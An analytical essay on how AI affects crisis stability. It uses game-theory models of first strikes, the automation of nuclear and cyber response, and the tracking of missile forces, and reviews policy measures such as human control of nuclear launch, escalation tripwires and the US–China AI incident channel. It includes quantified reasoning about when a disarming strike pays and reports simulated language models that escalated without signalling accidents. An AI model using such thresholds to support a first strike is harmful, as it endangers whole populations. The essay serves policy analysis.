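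Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether this kind of fear could drive two rational governments into a war that neither wanted. He compared them to a householder and a burglar, both armed, who meet downstairs at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

### When striking first pays

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compared the harm from mistakenly attacking with the harm from mistakenly failing to attack. A simplified version of his rule uses three quantities. *F* is a state's loss from a war it starts, *S* is its loss from a war that begins with the rival's surprise attack, and *p* is the probability it assigns to such an attack. If both sides wait, the state loses nothing. Its expected loss is therefore *pS* if it waits and *F* if it strikes, so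 striking gives the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. The numbers in the table and in all the worked examples that follow are illustrative.

| What AI does | *F* | *S* | Striking pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Makes the rival's surprise attack more damaging | 60 | 150 | 0.4 |
| Limits the damage from the rival's surprise attack | 60 | 75 | 0.8 |
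| Limits that damage and also blunts the rival's retaliation | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |

The last two rows can describe the same defence. Suppose the rival has 100 missiles and each one that lands does 1 unit of damage. All 100 land if the rival strikes first, but only 60 land if the country strikes first and destroys the other 40. An AI-run defence that stops 25 missiles of a well-planned attack cuts *S* to 75. It may do better against the 60 survivors, which would arrive in smaller and less organised groups. If it stops 30 of those, *F* falls to 30. The country now suffers less damage whoever strikes first, but striking first also becomes its better option once *p* passes 0.4, and its rival can work this out.

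Defences for missile bases, radars and command posts have a different effect. If they save weapons that the rival would otherwise have destroyed, the rival loses more in a war it starts. If this raises the rival's *F* from 60 to 80, its threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that they would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning. Automated defence therefore improves crisis stability most when it protects the forces a country would retaliate with. A shield over cities improves it less, and may even reduce it.

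The rule also assumes that waiting does no harm as long as the rival waits too. This is often false in cyber conflict, where an intruder may lose access to an enemy network as soon as someone notices the intrusion. Let *W* be the loss from waiting when no attack comes. Striking is then better than waiting when *p* is greater than (*F* − *W*)/(*S* − *W*). With *F* = 60, *S* = 100 and *W* = 20, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

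AI might reduce this pressure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that attackers who expect to break in quickly will feel less need to "use it or lose it". It argues that they will also feel less need to plant malicious software in advance during a crisis, a step that could provoke the other side. If *W* fell to 5, the threshold would rise back to about 0.58. But a rival that can break in quickly can also do more damage by surprise, which raises *S* and lowers the threshold again.

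If *W* reaches 60, striking is the better choice even when *p* is zero. This would be a preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later rather than because it fears an imminent attack. Powell (2006) showed that preventive and pre-emptive wars share a mechanism: power can shift quickly and by a large amount, and states cannot commit to not exploiting the shift. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers whether a state would attack a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. It gives reasons for doubt, since the leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, but adds that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

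### Fear that feeds on itself

Schelling found that fear does not multiply between two calculating players in the way one might expect, with each fearing the other's fear until somebody shoots. In his model, each player scores 1 for peace, 0.5 for striking first, −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack, and 0 for a simultaneous attack. Each also has a fixed probability of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, a mistake or an accident, and both players know these probabilities.

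If each side has a 20% probability of attacking by accident, both hold back, and the only remaining risk is an accidental attack. Once either probability passes 50%, both attack at once. There is no intermediate outcome, because if both sides know that the risk of an accidental attack is too low to justify striking first, they also know that neither has reason to worry that the other will strike first out of fear.

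Military technology could therefore become more dangerous for years without any visible effect. If each side puts *p* at 0.45, a fall in the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 changes nothing, but a further fall to 0.4 makes both attack. An observer who saw no harm from the first fall could wrongly conclude that the second would also be safe.

Faster forces could also bring a crisis closer to this point by giving each side more occasions for a mistake. In another version of the game, Schelling let the players move in turn. If each turn carries a 2% chance of an attack by mistake, the chance is about 18% over 10 turns and more than 50% over 35. Whoever moves first in a game that long should attack immediately. But this result requires each turn to add risk. Schelling pointed out that dividing the same total risk among more turns makes no difference. Two fleets of drones might meet hundreds of times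 a day, but few of those meetings could set off a surprise attack on a whole country.

Unlike calculating players, nervous ones can amplify each other's fear, with each becoming more likely to attack as the other's chance of attacking rises. For example, if each side's chance of attacking is 2% plus half of the other's chance, both settle at 4%. If it is 2% plus nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20%. If each side fully matches the other's increases, the chance keeps rising until someone attacks.

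A program that raises its own side's alert level whenever the enemy raises theirs acts like a nervous player, even though it feels nothing. The two booksellers' programs on Amazon reacted to each other in much the same way. The program's designers can choose how strongly it reacts, but not how strongly the enemy's program does. One side's restraint can still help a good deal. If one side responds to only half of the other's increases while the other overreacts by half, their chances settle at 12% and 20%. If both overreact, their chances keep rising.

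Schelling also argued that a state may gain by improving its enemy's warning system, or by visibly making its own surprise attacks less likely to work. He compared this to two business partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. In the first example, suppose a surprise attack succeeds only half the time and the attacker loses 100 when it fails. *F* is then 80 instead of 60, and the threshold is 0.8.

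Good AI-assisted warning on both sides might do the same. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), greater visibility could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way, and a state that knew its rival had such visibility would have less incentive to try one. The paper also warns that faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think.

### AI that hunts submarines and missile launchers

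AI would change *F* most if it let a state find and destroy the weapons its rival would retaliate with. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build advanced AI, includes a formula for this case as a comparison. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the loss from the strike itself. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize's value exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

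Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is small enough to ignore. The prize then has to be worth more than 1,000 if the chance of success is 50%, about 111 if it is 90%, and only about 10 if it is 99%. The last few percentage points matter far more than the first fifty. A tracking system that finds practically all of the enemy's weapons, rather than just most of them, could therefore change what a government is willing to fight over.

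Some evidence suggests that AI is making such tracking easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes drones that could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and software that could combine data from many sensors almost in real time. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect when a missile submarine passes. Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Office of Naval Research, set out to collect large sets of ocean data and train software to track better than people do. These are mostly possibilities and research aims, and none shows that a navy can follow a submarine for weeks.

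Submarines are difficult to track even with excellent software, because they can move far from where a sensor last detected them. If a sensor detects a submarine crossing a line at 9 km an hour, a day later it could be anywhere in a half-circle with a radius of 216 km, an area of about 73,000 square kilometres. Horowitz thinks that tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would require so many sensors that AI alone could not solve the problem. He accepts that the danger would be greater if batteries, communications and AI all improved faster than most experts expect.

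On land, the attacker has to track all the launchers at once while the defender hides them and puts out decoys. SIPRI's researchers add that an attacker needs enough weapons to destroy hardened silos and scattered air bases.

Small submarine fleets have the same weakness as small missile arsenals. Britain has four missile submarines and may have only one at sea. If an enemy had a 50% chance of following any given submarine, it would have a 50% chance of following the only one Britain had at sea. Its chance of following all the submarines of a country with eight at sea would be about 0.4%, if each attempt were independent.

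The obvious response to better tracking is to build more missiles. Suppose a government wants 20 missiles to survive a first strike. If the enemy can destroy 80% of them, the government needs 100, and if AI raises that share to 95%, it needs 400. Schelling noticed that the danger of surprise attack could reverse the usual advice about disarmament, because deterrence depends on how many missiles survive a first strike. At 95%, a treaty that cut both sides to 100 missiles would leave either side with only five after a first strike by the other.

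A government could also respond by preparing to fire as soon as it receives a warning, or by giving junior commanders authority to launch. Both options are cheaper and quicker than building missiles, but they make mistakes more dangerous.

Governments will react to what they believe about tracking, which may differ from what the technology can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that countermeasures could defeat attempts at a disarming strike, even by an AI far more capable than people. But the paper also warns that fear of such a strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. A navy that cannot find enemy submarines has no easy way to prove it, and may prefer to keep the enemy worried. SIPRI's researchers think that states with AI-enabled weapons may also feel emboldened to strike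 a nuclear-armed enemy's forces, and a government that believed its supplier's promises about tracking could do so without the 99% it needs.

### Handing the response to a machine

A state that fears a surprise attack may want a machine to respond, because people could be too slow. But automation also increases the risk of responding to an attack that is not happening. Suppose two rivals each have a 1% chance of a serious false alarm during a crisis, and that officers who check the evidence stop 95% of false alarms before they lead to war, while an automated system stops 50%.

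| Who automates | Risk from each side | Risk of war by false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05% and 0.05% | About 0.1% |
| One | 0.5% and 0.05% | 0.55% |
| Both | 0.5% and 0.5% | About 1% |

The 1% figure is a guess, but not an absurd one. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports that warning systems produced 1,152 false alarms of a nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or about 144 a year. People recognised all of them in time. It also reports a calculation from the 1980s, later refined, that several systems would wrongly indicate a massive attack at the same moment about once in seven years. At that rate, the chance would reach 1% after nearly four weeks of crisis. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so 1% may be too high for a short crisis, unless crises make false alarms more common.

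Suppose automation also cuts the chance of losing to a real surprise attack from 30% to 10%, and the government considers such a loss exactly as bad as a war by false alarm. Automating adds 0.45 percentage points to the risk of a false-alarm war but removes 20 percentage points from the risk of losing if a real attack comes. It therefore lowers the overall risk only if the chance of a real attack is greater than 0.45/20, or 2.25%.

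This threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Automating pays when a real attack is likelier than |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25% |
| Automated response stops 90% of false alarms | 0.25% |
| Officers under stress stop only 80% of false alarms | 1.5% |
| A false-alarm war is ten times as bad as losing to a surprise attack | 22.5% |
| Well-hidden forces already cut the chance of losing to 12% | 22.5% |
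| A false alarm does only a hundredth as much harm | About 0.02% |

The last row resembles a ship's gun, where a false alarm wastes some ammunition. The row where a false-alarm war is ten times as bad is closer to nuclear retaliation. A government can therefore sensibly automate the gun but not its nuclear missiles, without changing its attitude to AI. The row about well-hidden forces supports Horowitz's view that states confident of surviving a first strike will take fewer risks with automation, because it would gain them little.

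Automation is more attractive if officers do worse under stress. This may be the hardest point for people who rely on human control, because leaders in a crisis already tend to believe alarms more readily. But nobody has measured how many false alarms an automated nuclear response would stop.

The temptation to respond automatically is greater in a cyberattack because the damage seems easier to reverse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was reportedly developing in 2014 to detect and block cyberattacks without human help. The paper warns that if several countries retaliated automatically, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before anyone intervened. The danger comes from striking back, not from blocking the attack, and is greatest if the retaliation hits a network that also carries nuclear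 orders.

The calculation so far leaves out the harm to the rival. A war started by a false alarm hurts both countries, so a state that automates also adds 0.45 percentage points to its rival's risk. Someone who cared equally about both countries would include that added risk, and would automate only if the chance of a real attack was above 4.5%. If the chance is between 2.25% and 4.5%, a government that considers only its own country will automate, even though this does more harm than good to the two countries combined.

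Automating may also raise the rival's estimate of the chance of a real attack. The rival knows that the chance of an accidental launch against it has risen from 0.05% to 0.5%, and it may suspect that the new system is meant for a surprise attack. In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys of the British public, people saw Russia as a greater threat after an explicit threat backed by automation than after a vague one. If the rival's estimate rises from 2% to 3%, it passes the 2.25% threshold and the rival automates too. The country that automated first expected a 0.55% risk from false alarms and now faces 1%.

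Delegating a decision to a ship or a drone can also lower the threshold for shooting. Johnson imagines a war over Taiwan in which an American ship's AI mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and destroys part of it. For the ship alone, that might be the right choice. If shooting first does 5 units of harm and being attacked does 100, shooting is better for the ship once the estimated chance of an attack passes 5%. The US government also has to consider the risk that a skirmish becomes a war, so it might want the ship to wait until the chance reaches 60%. Software that protects the ship as designed would then fire far too early for the government's purposes, unless its instructions accounted for that wider risk.

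### Two games and what a promise can do

Whether two rivals can avoid this outcome depends on why they want to automate. The table uses the same figures for false alarms and a 3% chance of a real attack, which is each side's estimate whatever the other does. It shows each country's risk of war by false alarm plus its risk of losing to a surprise attack. If neither automates, for example, each faces a 0.1% risk from false alarms and a 0.9% risk from surprise attack (30% of 3%), or 1.0% in total.

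| | B keeps human checks | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human checks** | A 1.00%, B 1.00% | A 1.45%, B 0.85% |
| **A automates** | A 0.85%, B 1.45% | A 1.30%, B 1.30% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps human checks, A does better by automating, because 0.85% is less than 1.00%. If B automates, A still does better by automating, because 1.30% is less than 1.45%. B reasons the same way, so both automate and end up at 1.30%, although both would have preferred 1.00%.

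Now suppose the danger comes mainly from the other side's automation. Each country puts the chance of a real attack at 1% if its rival keeps human checks and 4% if its rival automates, because fast automated forces might make the rival more confident that a surprise attack would work.

| | B keeps human checks | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human checks** | A 0.40%, B 0.40% | A 1.75%, B 0.65% |
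| **A automates** | A 0.65%, B 1.75% | A 1.40%, B 1.40% |

This is an assurance game. A does better by matching B, whether B keeps human checks or automates. Both sides can settle at 0.40% or at 1.40%, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, B's promise not to automate has no effect on its own, because A gains by automating even if it believes B, and B knows this. Only an agreement that someone can check and enforce changes the outcome. In the assurance game, A will keep human checks if it thinks the chance that B will automate is below about 42%. A promise that lowers A's estimate from 60% to 30% therefore changes A's decision, even though nobody can inspect B's computers.

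The NSCAI commissioners called automated nuclear launch a classic prisoner's dilemma, but their recommendation that the United States, Russia and China promise to leave nuclear use to people depends on it being an assurance game. They admitted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that nobody could verify these promises, but they hoped an American promise would reduce other countries' fear of a sudden AI-enabled strike by the United States. That would help if a rival automates because it fears such a strike.

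*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of mathematical models, discusses the same distinction for the decision to attack. It points out that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's natural state of war was not a prisoner's dilemma, because he thought most people would prefer peace if they could be sure of others. They had to suspect everyone because they could not tell who was wicked. In the models, a few governments are hawks that attack whatever the other side does, and outsiders cannot tell which ones they are.

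A small number of hawks, meaning governments that would automate in any case, can lead many others to automate. Suppose that 10% of governments are hawks, another 10% would automate if they thought the chance that their rival had automated was above 5%, another 10% if it was above 15%, another 10% if it was above 25%, and so on. The hawks alone make the chance 10%, so the second group automates. That raises the chance to 20%, so the third group automates, and eventually every government does. If only 4% were hawks, the chance would be below the second group's 5% threshold, and no other government would follow.

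Talk can sometimes stop the process. In one model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, each government sends a friendly or a tough message before it decides whether to attack. The most peaceful governments send friendly messages and hold back if they receive one. Hawks also send friendly messages, but attack anyway. Governments in the middle send tough messages because they want to find out what the other side will do and match it. A peaceful government that receives a friendly message can't tell whether it came from a hawk, so holding back is worth the risk only if hawks are rare. China's 2024 statement that people must control nuclear weapons is weak evidence about its intentions, since a hawk would have made it too. The statement can still help if other governments already thought China was unlikely to be a hawk.

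Governments can also automate for reasons unrelated to a rival's automation, such as making their nuclear threats more credible or guarding against disobedient officers. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that some scholars have proposed an American version of the Soviet "dead hand". The assurance game is plausible for the United States and China, whose forces are hard to destroy. It is less plausible for North Korea, which has much to fear from a first strike whether or not American forces are automated.

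### Objections to the models

One objection is that preemptive wars hardly ever happen. The teaching page Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* says they should be uncommon because the advantage of striking first is rarely greater than the losses from war. Even the standard example, the outbreak of war in 1914, is disputed. Many writers have said that each power hurried to attack because it feared being attacked first, but Baliga and Sjöström note that the historian Fritz Fischer blamed German plans for expansion.

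Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), summarised in the course notes *Bargaining*, that first-strike advantages seldom make an attack the best choice but leave fewer peaceful settlements that both sides would accept. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and war would inflict losses worth 20 on each. Each expects a net gain of 30 from fighting, so both would accept any settlement that gives each at least 30. If AI lets whoever attacks first win 60% of the time, each expects a net gain of 40 from attacking, and the range of shares both would accept shrinks from 30–70 to 40–60. The range disappears only if the attacker would win more than 70% of the time.

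In Fearon's version, AI makes war more likely without any sudden panic. Governments always misjudge each other to some degree when they bargain, and a demand that would once have been only excessive can now lead to war. This danger seems more realistic than two governments racing to strike first, because it requires only a moderate advantage for the attacker. It would also be much harder to notice afterwards, since historians would blame the territorial dispute.

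The models also simplify how people make decisions. Baliga and Sjöström say that the models in their survey mostly treat each state as a single actor that perceives everything correctly and reasons without limit. But many of the dangers of AI in a crisis come from human error, such as an analyst trusting a chatbot or a crew misreading a screen. The values of *F*, *S* and *p* can include the results of such mistakes, but don't explain why people make them. No leader has a reliable figure for *p*, and one who thought in these terms might still hesitate to kill millions of people on the basis of a fraction above 0.6.

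The delegation model also assumes that every alarm which passes the checks leads to war. This makes automation look too dangerous, since governments could still stop after a first exchange. The model's other assumption, that the two sides' false alarms are independent, may make automation look too safe. If one side's system reacts to a false alarm by moving its launchers, the other side's system may correctly detect the movement and treat it as preparation for an attack. The real risk when both automate could then be well above 1%.

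Most of the formal work on first strikes is older than modern AI, and some of the newer work concerns a different contest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mainly models rivals racing to build an AI that would dominate everyone else. In that model, waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the other player will go ahead anyway, and no threat of retaliation holds either back. This conclusion assumes that the winner gains complete control, which present military AI does not offer. In the delegation example, one country's restraint still helps when its rival automates, because the risk of war by false alarm stays at 0.55% instead of rising to 1%. But the country that holds back accepts a 30% chance of losing if a real attack comes, while its rival gets half the benefit without giving anything up.

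## Rules and designs meant to keep the defence and reduce the risk

Few governments will leave their forces less automated than a rival's if that makes them much more likely to lose to a surprise attack. The measures most likely to be adopted therefore leave automatic missile defence and network defence unrestricted, and restrict something a country can more easily do without.

The table shows which cause of war each measure would help to prevent, whether a rival could verify the measure, and how much it would weaken defence.

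| Measure | Route to war | Can a rival check it? | Cost in defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that only people decide on nuclear use | A machine launches by mistake | No | Very little for a state whose forces would survive a first strike |
| Testing before use | Software malfunctions or mistakes a target | Hardly | New software arrives later |
| Automatic stops until a person approves | Two automated forces react to each other | No | Slower counter-attacks |
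| Rules for encounters between autonomous forces | A collision or a misread manoeuvre | Yes, by watching | Less close surveillance of the enemy |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | An accident looks like an attack | Only in part | None, apart from the information it gives away |
| Limits in a supplier's contract | Unreliable software attacks on its own | No | The armed forces may lose the supplier |
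| A ban on autonomous weapons | Two automated forces react to each other | No | High, unless it exempts last-moment defences |

None of these measures would stop a leader who starts a war deliberately because AI seems to promise a quick victory.

### The promise that people decide on nuclear use

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, that the United States state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It proposed including this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, and pressing Russia and China to say the same. The commissioners were not optimistic about China, whose representatives had hesitated over such a promise in unofficial talks.

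The Biden administration followed this advice in its 2022 review, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had moved further than the commissioners expected, though it may have had its own reasons.

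Congress put the principle into law in December 2024, when the annual defence act declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for a person to act before a president's nuclear order takes effect. The act sets no penalty and gives nobody an obvious way to enforce the policy. But having it in law still matters, because the board that Hegseth set up in January 2026 can waive only requirements that are not written into law.

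The United States, Britain, France and China have made the promise explicitly, and Pakistan has endorsed similar wording. Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision for the president, and India's reserves it for the civilian political leadership, but neither mentions AI. Counting both would stretch the total to seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. This is close to the opposite of the promise, though "automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders.

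In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control where states use AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. The United States had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so its vote suggests that the nuclear powers don't want other countries to write the rules.

The promise requires only that the president give the order. A program can still merge the satellite and radar data, estimate the chance of an attack and rank the president's options. The commissioners themselves wanted AI in early warning. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify possible threats, and the Lima statement does not prohibit this.

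Suppose a machine would launch after every false warning and a president would launch after one in five (the numbers are invented). The promise to leave the decision to the president would then remove 80% of the danger from false warnings. If poor AI advice led the president to launch after two in five, the remaining danger would double even though the promise had been kept.

The American wording goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers actions that *inform* the decision. But an officer who reads a program's summary and passes it on is also "in the loop". A stricter rule would require that raw data from at least two kinds of sensor reach people without passing through the same software. That would require some staff and perhaps add a minute or two, and a rival could not confirm that the rule was being followed.

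### American rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often say it does. Senior officials have to approve a new lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it.

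The NSCAI commissioners defended the loose wording. They thought that a person who authorises an attack on a group of targets remains accountable even if the weapon carries out the later steps alone. They also thought that requiring approval of each step might lead commanders to use cruder weapons. They would ask for more frequent approval in a city, where things change quickly, than under water.

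The 2023 revision exempts some defences from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that protect a ship or base from very fast or very large attacks. The exempt defences are largely those with the strongest case for automation, so the directive already treats a Phalanx gun differently from a drone that hunts for targets.

The directive is a departmental policy, not a law, so Hegseth's board could presumably waive the review for a particular weapon without changing the text. Congress has ordered the department to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and fields. Members of Congress may therefore learn of a waiver, but a foreign government deciding how much to fear American drones probably would not.

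### What testing can show

Directive 3000.09 also requires new tests when a software change alters how a weapon operates. The rarer failures must be, the more trials testers need. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. For less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000.

Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. Testing them in that time would take 100 or 1,000 trials a day, which is possible in simulation but not in live trials with aircraft and missiles. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but a crisis may be different, and no test range has the enemy's software.

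Delaying an update is more dangerous for some systems than for others. If a new version of a ship's defence recognises a drone that the old one misses, three extra months of testing may lead to deaths. Software that drafts intelligence reports or ranks options for a campaign does not stop incoming missiles, so the same delay does much less harm. A sensible rule would therefore allow quick updates to last-moment defences and demand slower, harder tests of advisory systems, whereas the Pentagon's 30-day target applies to both alike.

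### Stops that wait for a person

The commissioners also suggested that the United States, Russia and China build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. In certain situations, the software would have to wait for a person before escalating the fighting. The stock exchange that paused trading for five seconds in the 2010 crash had a similar safeguard, but the exchange could pause all its traders at once.

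A tripwire can help even if only one side has it. Suppose two drone forces each answer an attack with twice as many shots as they received. Side A fires 10, B answers with 20, A answers with 40, and the numbers keep doubling. Now suppose A's software may not fire more than 30 shots in a round without approval. A fires 10, B 20, A 30 and B 60. After that, A stays at 30 and B at 60, so the exchange stops growing even though B has no limit.

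But A now has half as many shots as B until somebody approves more, and it may lose much of its force while it waits. It can reduce that risk by limiting only shots at enemy launchers, aircraft or territory, and exempting shots at weapons flying towards its own ships. The ships could then keep defending themselves while an officer decides whether to hit back.

The limit should depend on things a machine can measure reliably, such as the number of shots, the distance to the target or whether the target lies across a border. A tripwire that depends on whether the enemy "intends to escalate" would fail whenever the software misjudged the enemy's intentions. Designers also have to decide what happens if the enemy jams the link to the officer, because a drone that is free to attack once it loses contact has no tripwire when one is most needed.

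### Rules of the road for autonomous forces

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks in which one side pointed guns or missile launchers at the other, and required the two navies to meet regularly to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit weapons. Inspectors were unnecessary because each captain could see what the other ship did.

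The commissioners proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. They left the rules open, but a minimum distance is an obvious candidate. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second needs 20 seconds to cover 1 km and five minutes to cover 15 km. If two swarms stay 15 km apart, their commanders have time to ask about a sudden turn, regardless of how each side's secret software would have reacted at close range.

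A rival can't see whether a vessel steers itself or takes orders from a distant operator, so the rules would have to apply to all uncrewed craft. This has little downside, since a remotely controlled drone can cause a collision too. The rules would weaken defence because patrols could not follow an enemy force as closely.

Such an agreement would help most in peacetime and at the start of a crisis, because neither side will keep its distance once shooting starts. Johnson's fictional war over Taiwan begins when a patrol boat and an autonomous vessel collide, and rules of this kind might have prevented the collision.

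A country may also be able to see a violation without being able to stop it. China and the United States both accepted a voluntary code for encounters at sea in 2014, but in June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, about 150 yards away.

### The incident channel and other talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents at their summit in Washington in September 2026. The American text calls these "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both texts, the governments also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi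 said during the visit that AI must always remain under human control.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were setting up the channel to warn each other quickly of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 17 November the talks were still to come. Officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

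Experts expect the channel to cover mostly non-military incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely reason for an alert is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an event must be to warrant an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

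This would address one way a war could start. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could easily take it for the start of an attack. In Payne's simulated crises, the language models never told their opponents that an escalation had been an accident, so a government would need people ready to tell the other side.

The message also has to be believable, since a real attacker would say "it was an accident" too. The claim is more convincing if the sender includes information that would ruin a real attack, such as how the agent got in and how to block it. Governments will hesitate to share this information. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Zier, a former Pentagon official now at OpenAI, as advising Washington to pay attention to what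 it can expect in return for what it shares.

A call during a crisis can help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow.

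Larger meetings have produced less. At the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on human responsibility, testing and training. The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024. Neither document is binding, so the drop in signatories matters mainly as a sign that the United States has become less willing to make general commitments about military AI.

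The UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in New York in 2026 on what military AI means for peace and security. A separate group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* explains that the group's current mandate ends in 2026, and that states then have to decide whether to begin formal negotiations. The New York exchanges are broader because they can cover the software that picks targets and advises commanders, which the Geneva talks have mostly left aside.

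### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a contract dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic feared that AI was unreliable and wanted to keep the military from using Claude for autonomous killing. The department feared going without AI and did not want any supplier to limit what it could do in a war.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough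 for such warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also offered several times to help the department change supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Judge Rita Lin later remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

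The department's best argument is that commanders need certainty in battle. A crew with 14 seconds to stop a missile has no time to negotiate with a supplier. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports the department's concern that commanders could not be sure the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, says a company may decline the military's business but cannot become part of its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

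But Judge Lin's order describes the limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The model might still refuse a request because of its training. PJ Media mentions refusals that involved threat assessments and classified documents. Lin's order attributes an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version.

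The disputed limit also had little effect on the defences that most need automation, because guns such as Phalanx follow fixed rules and contain no language model. It could weaken defence more if armed forces come to rely on such models to direct drones when the enemy jams their radio links. But Anthropic's limits left most of the risk from AI advice in place. Its terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and a chatbot's mistake in that kind of analysis nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

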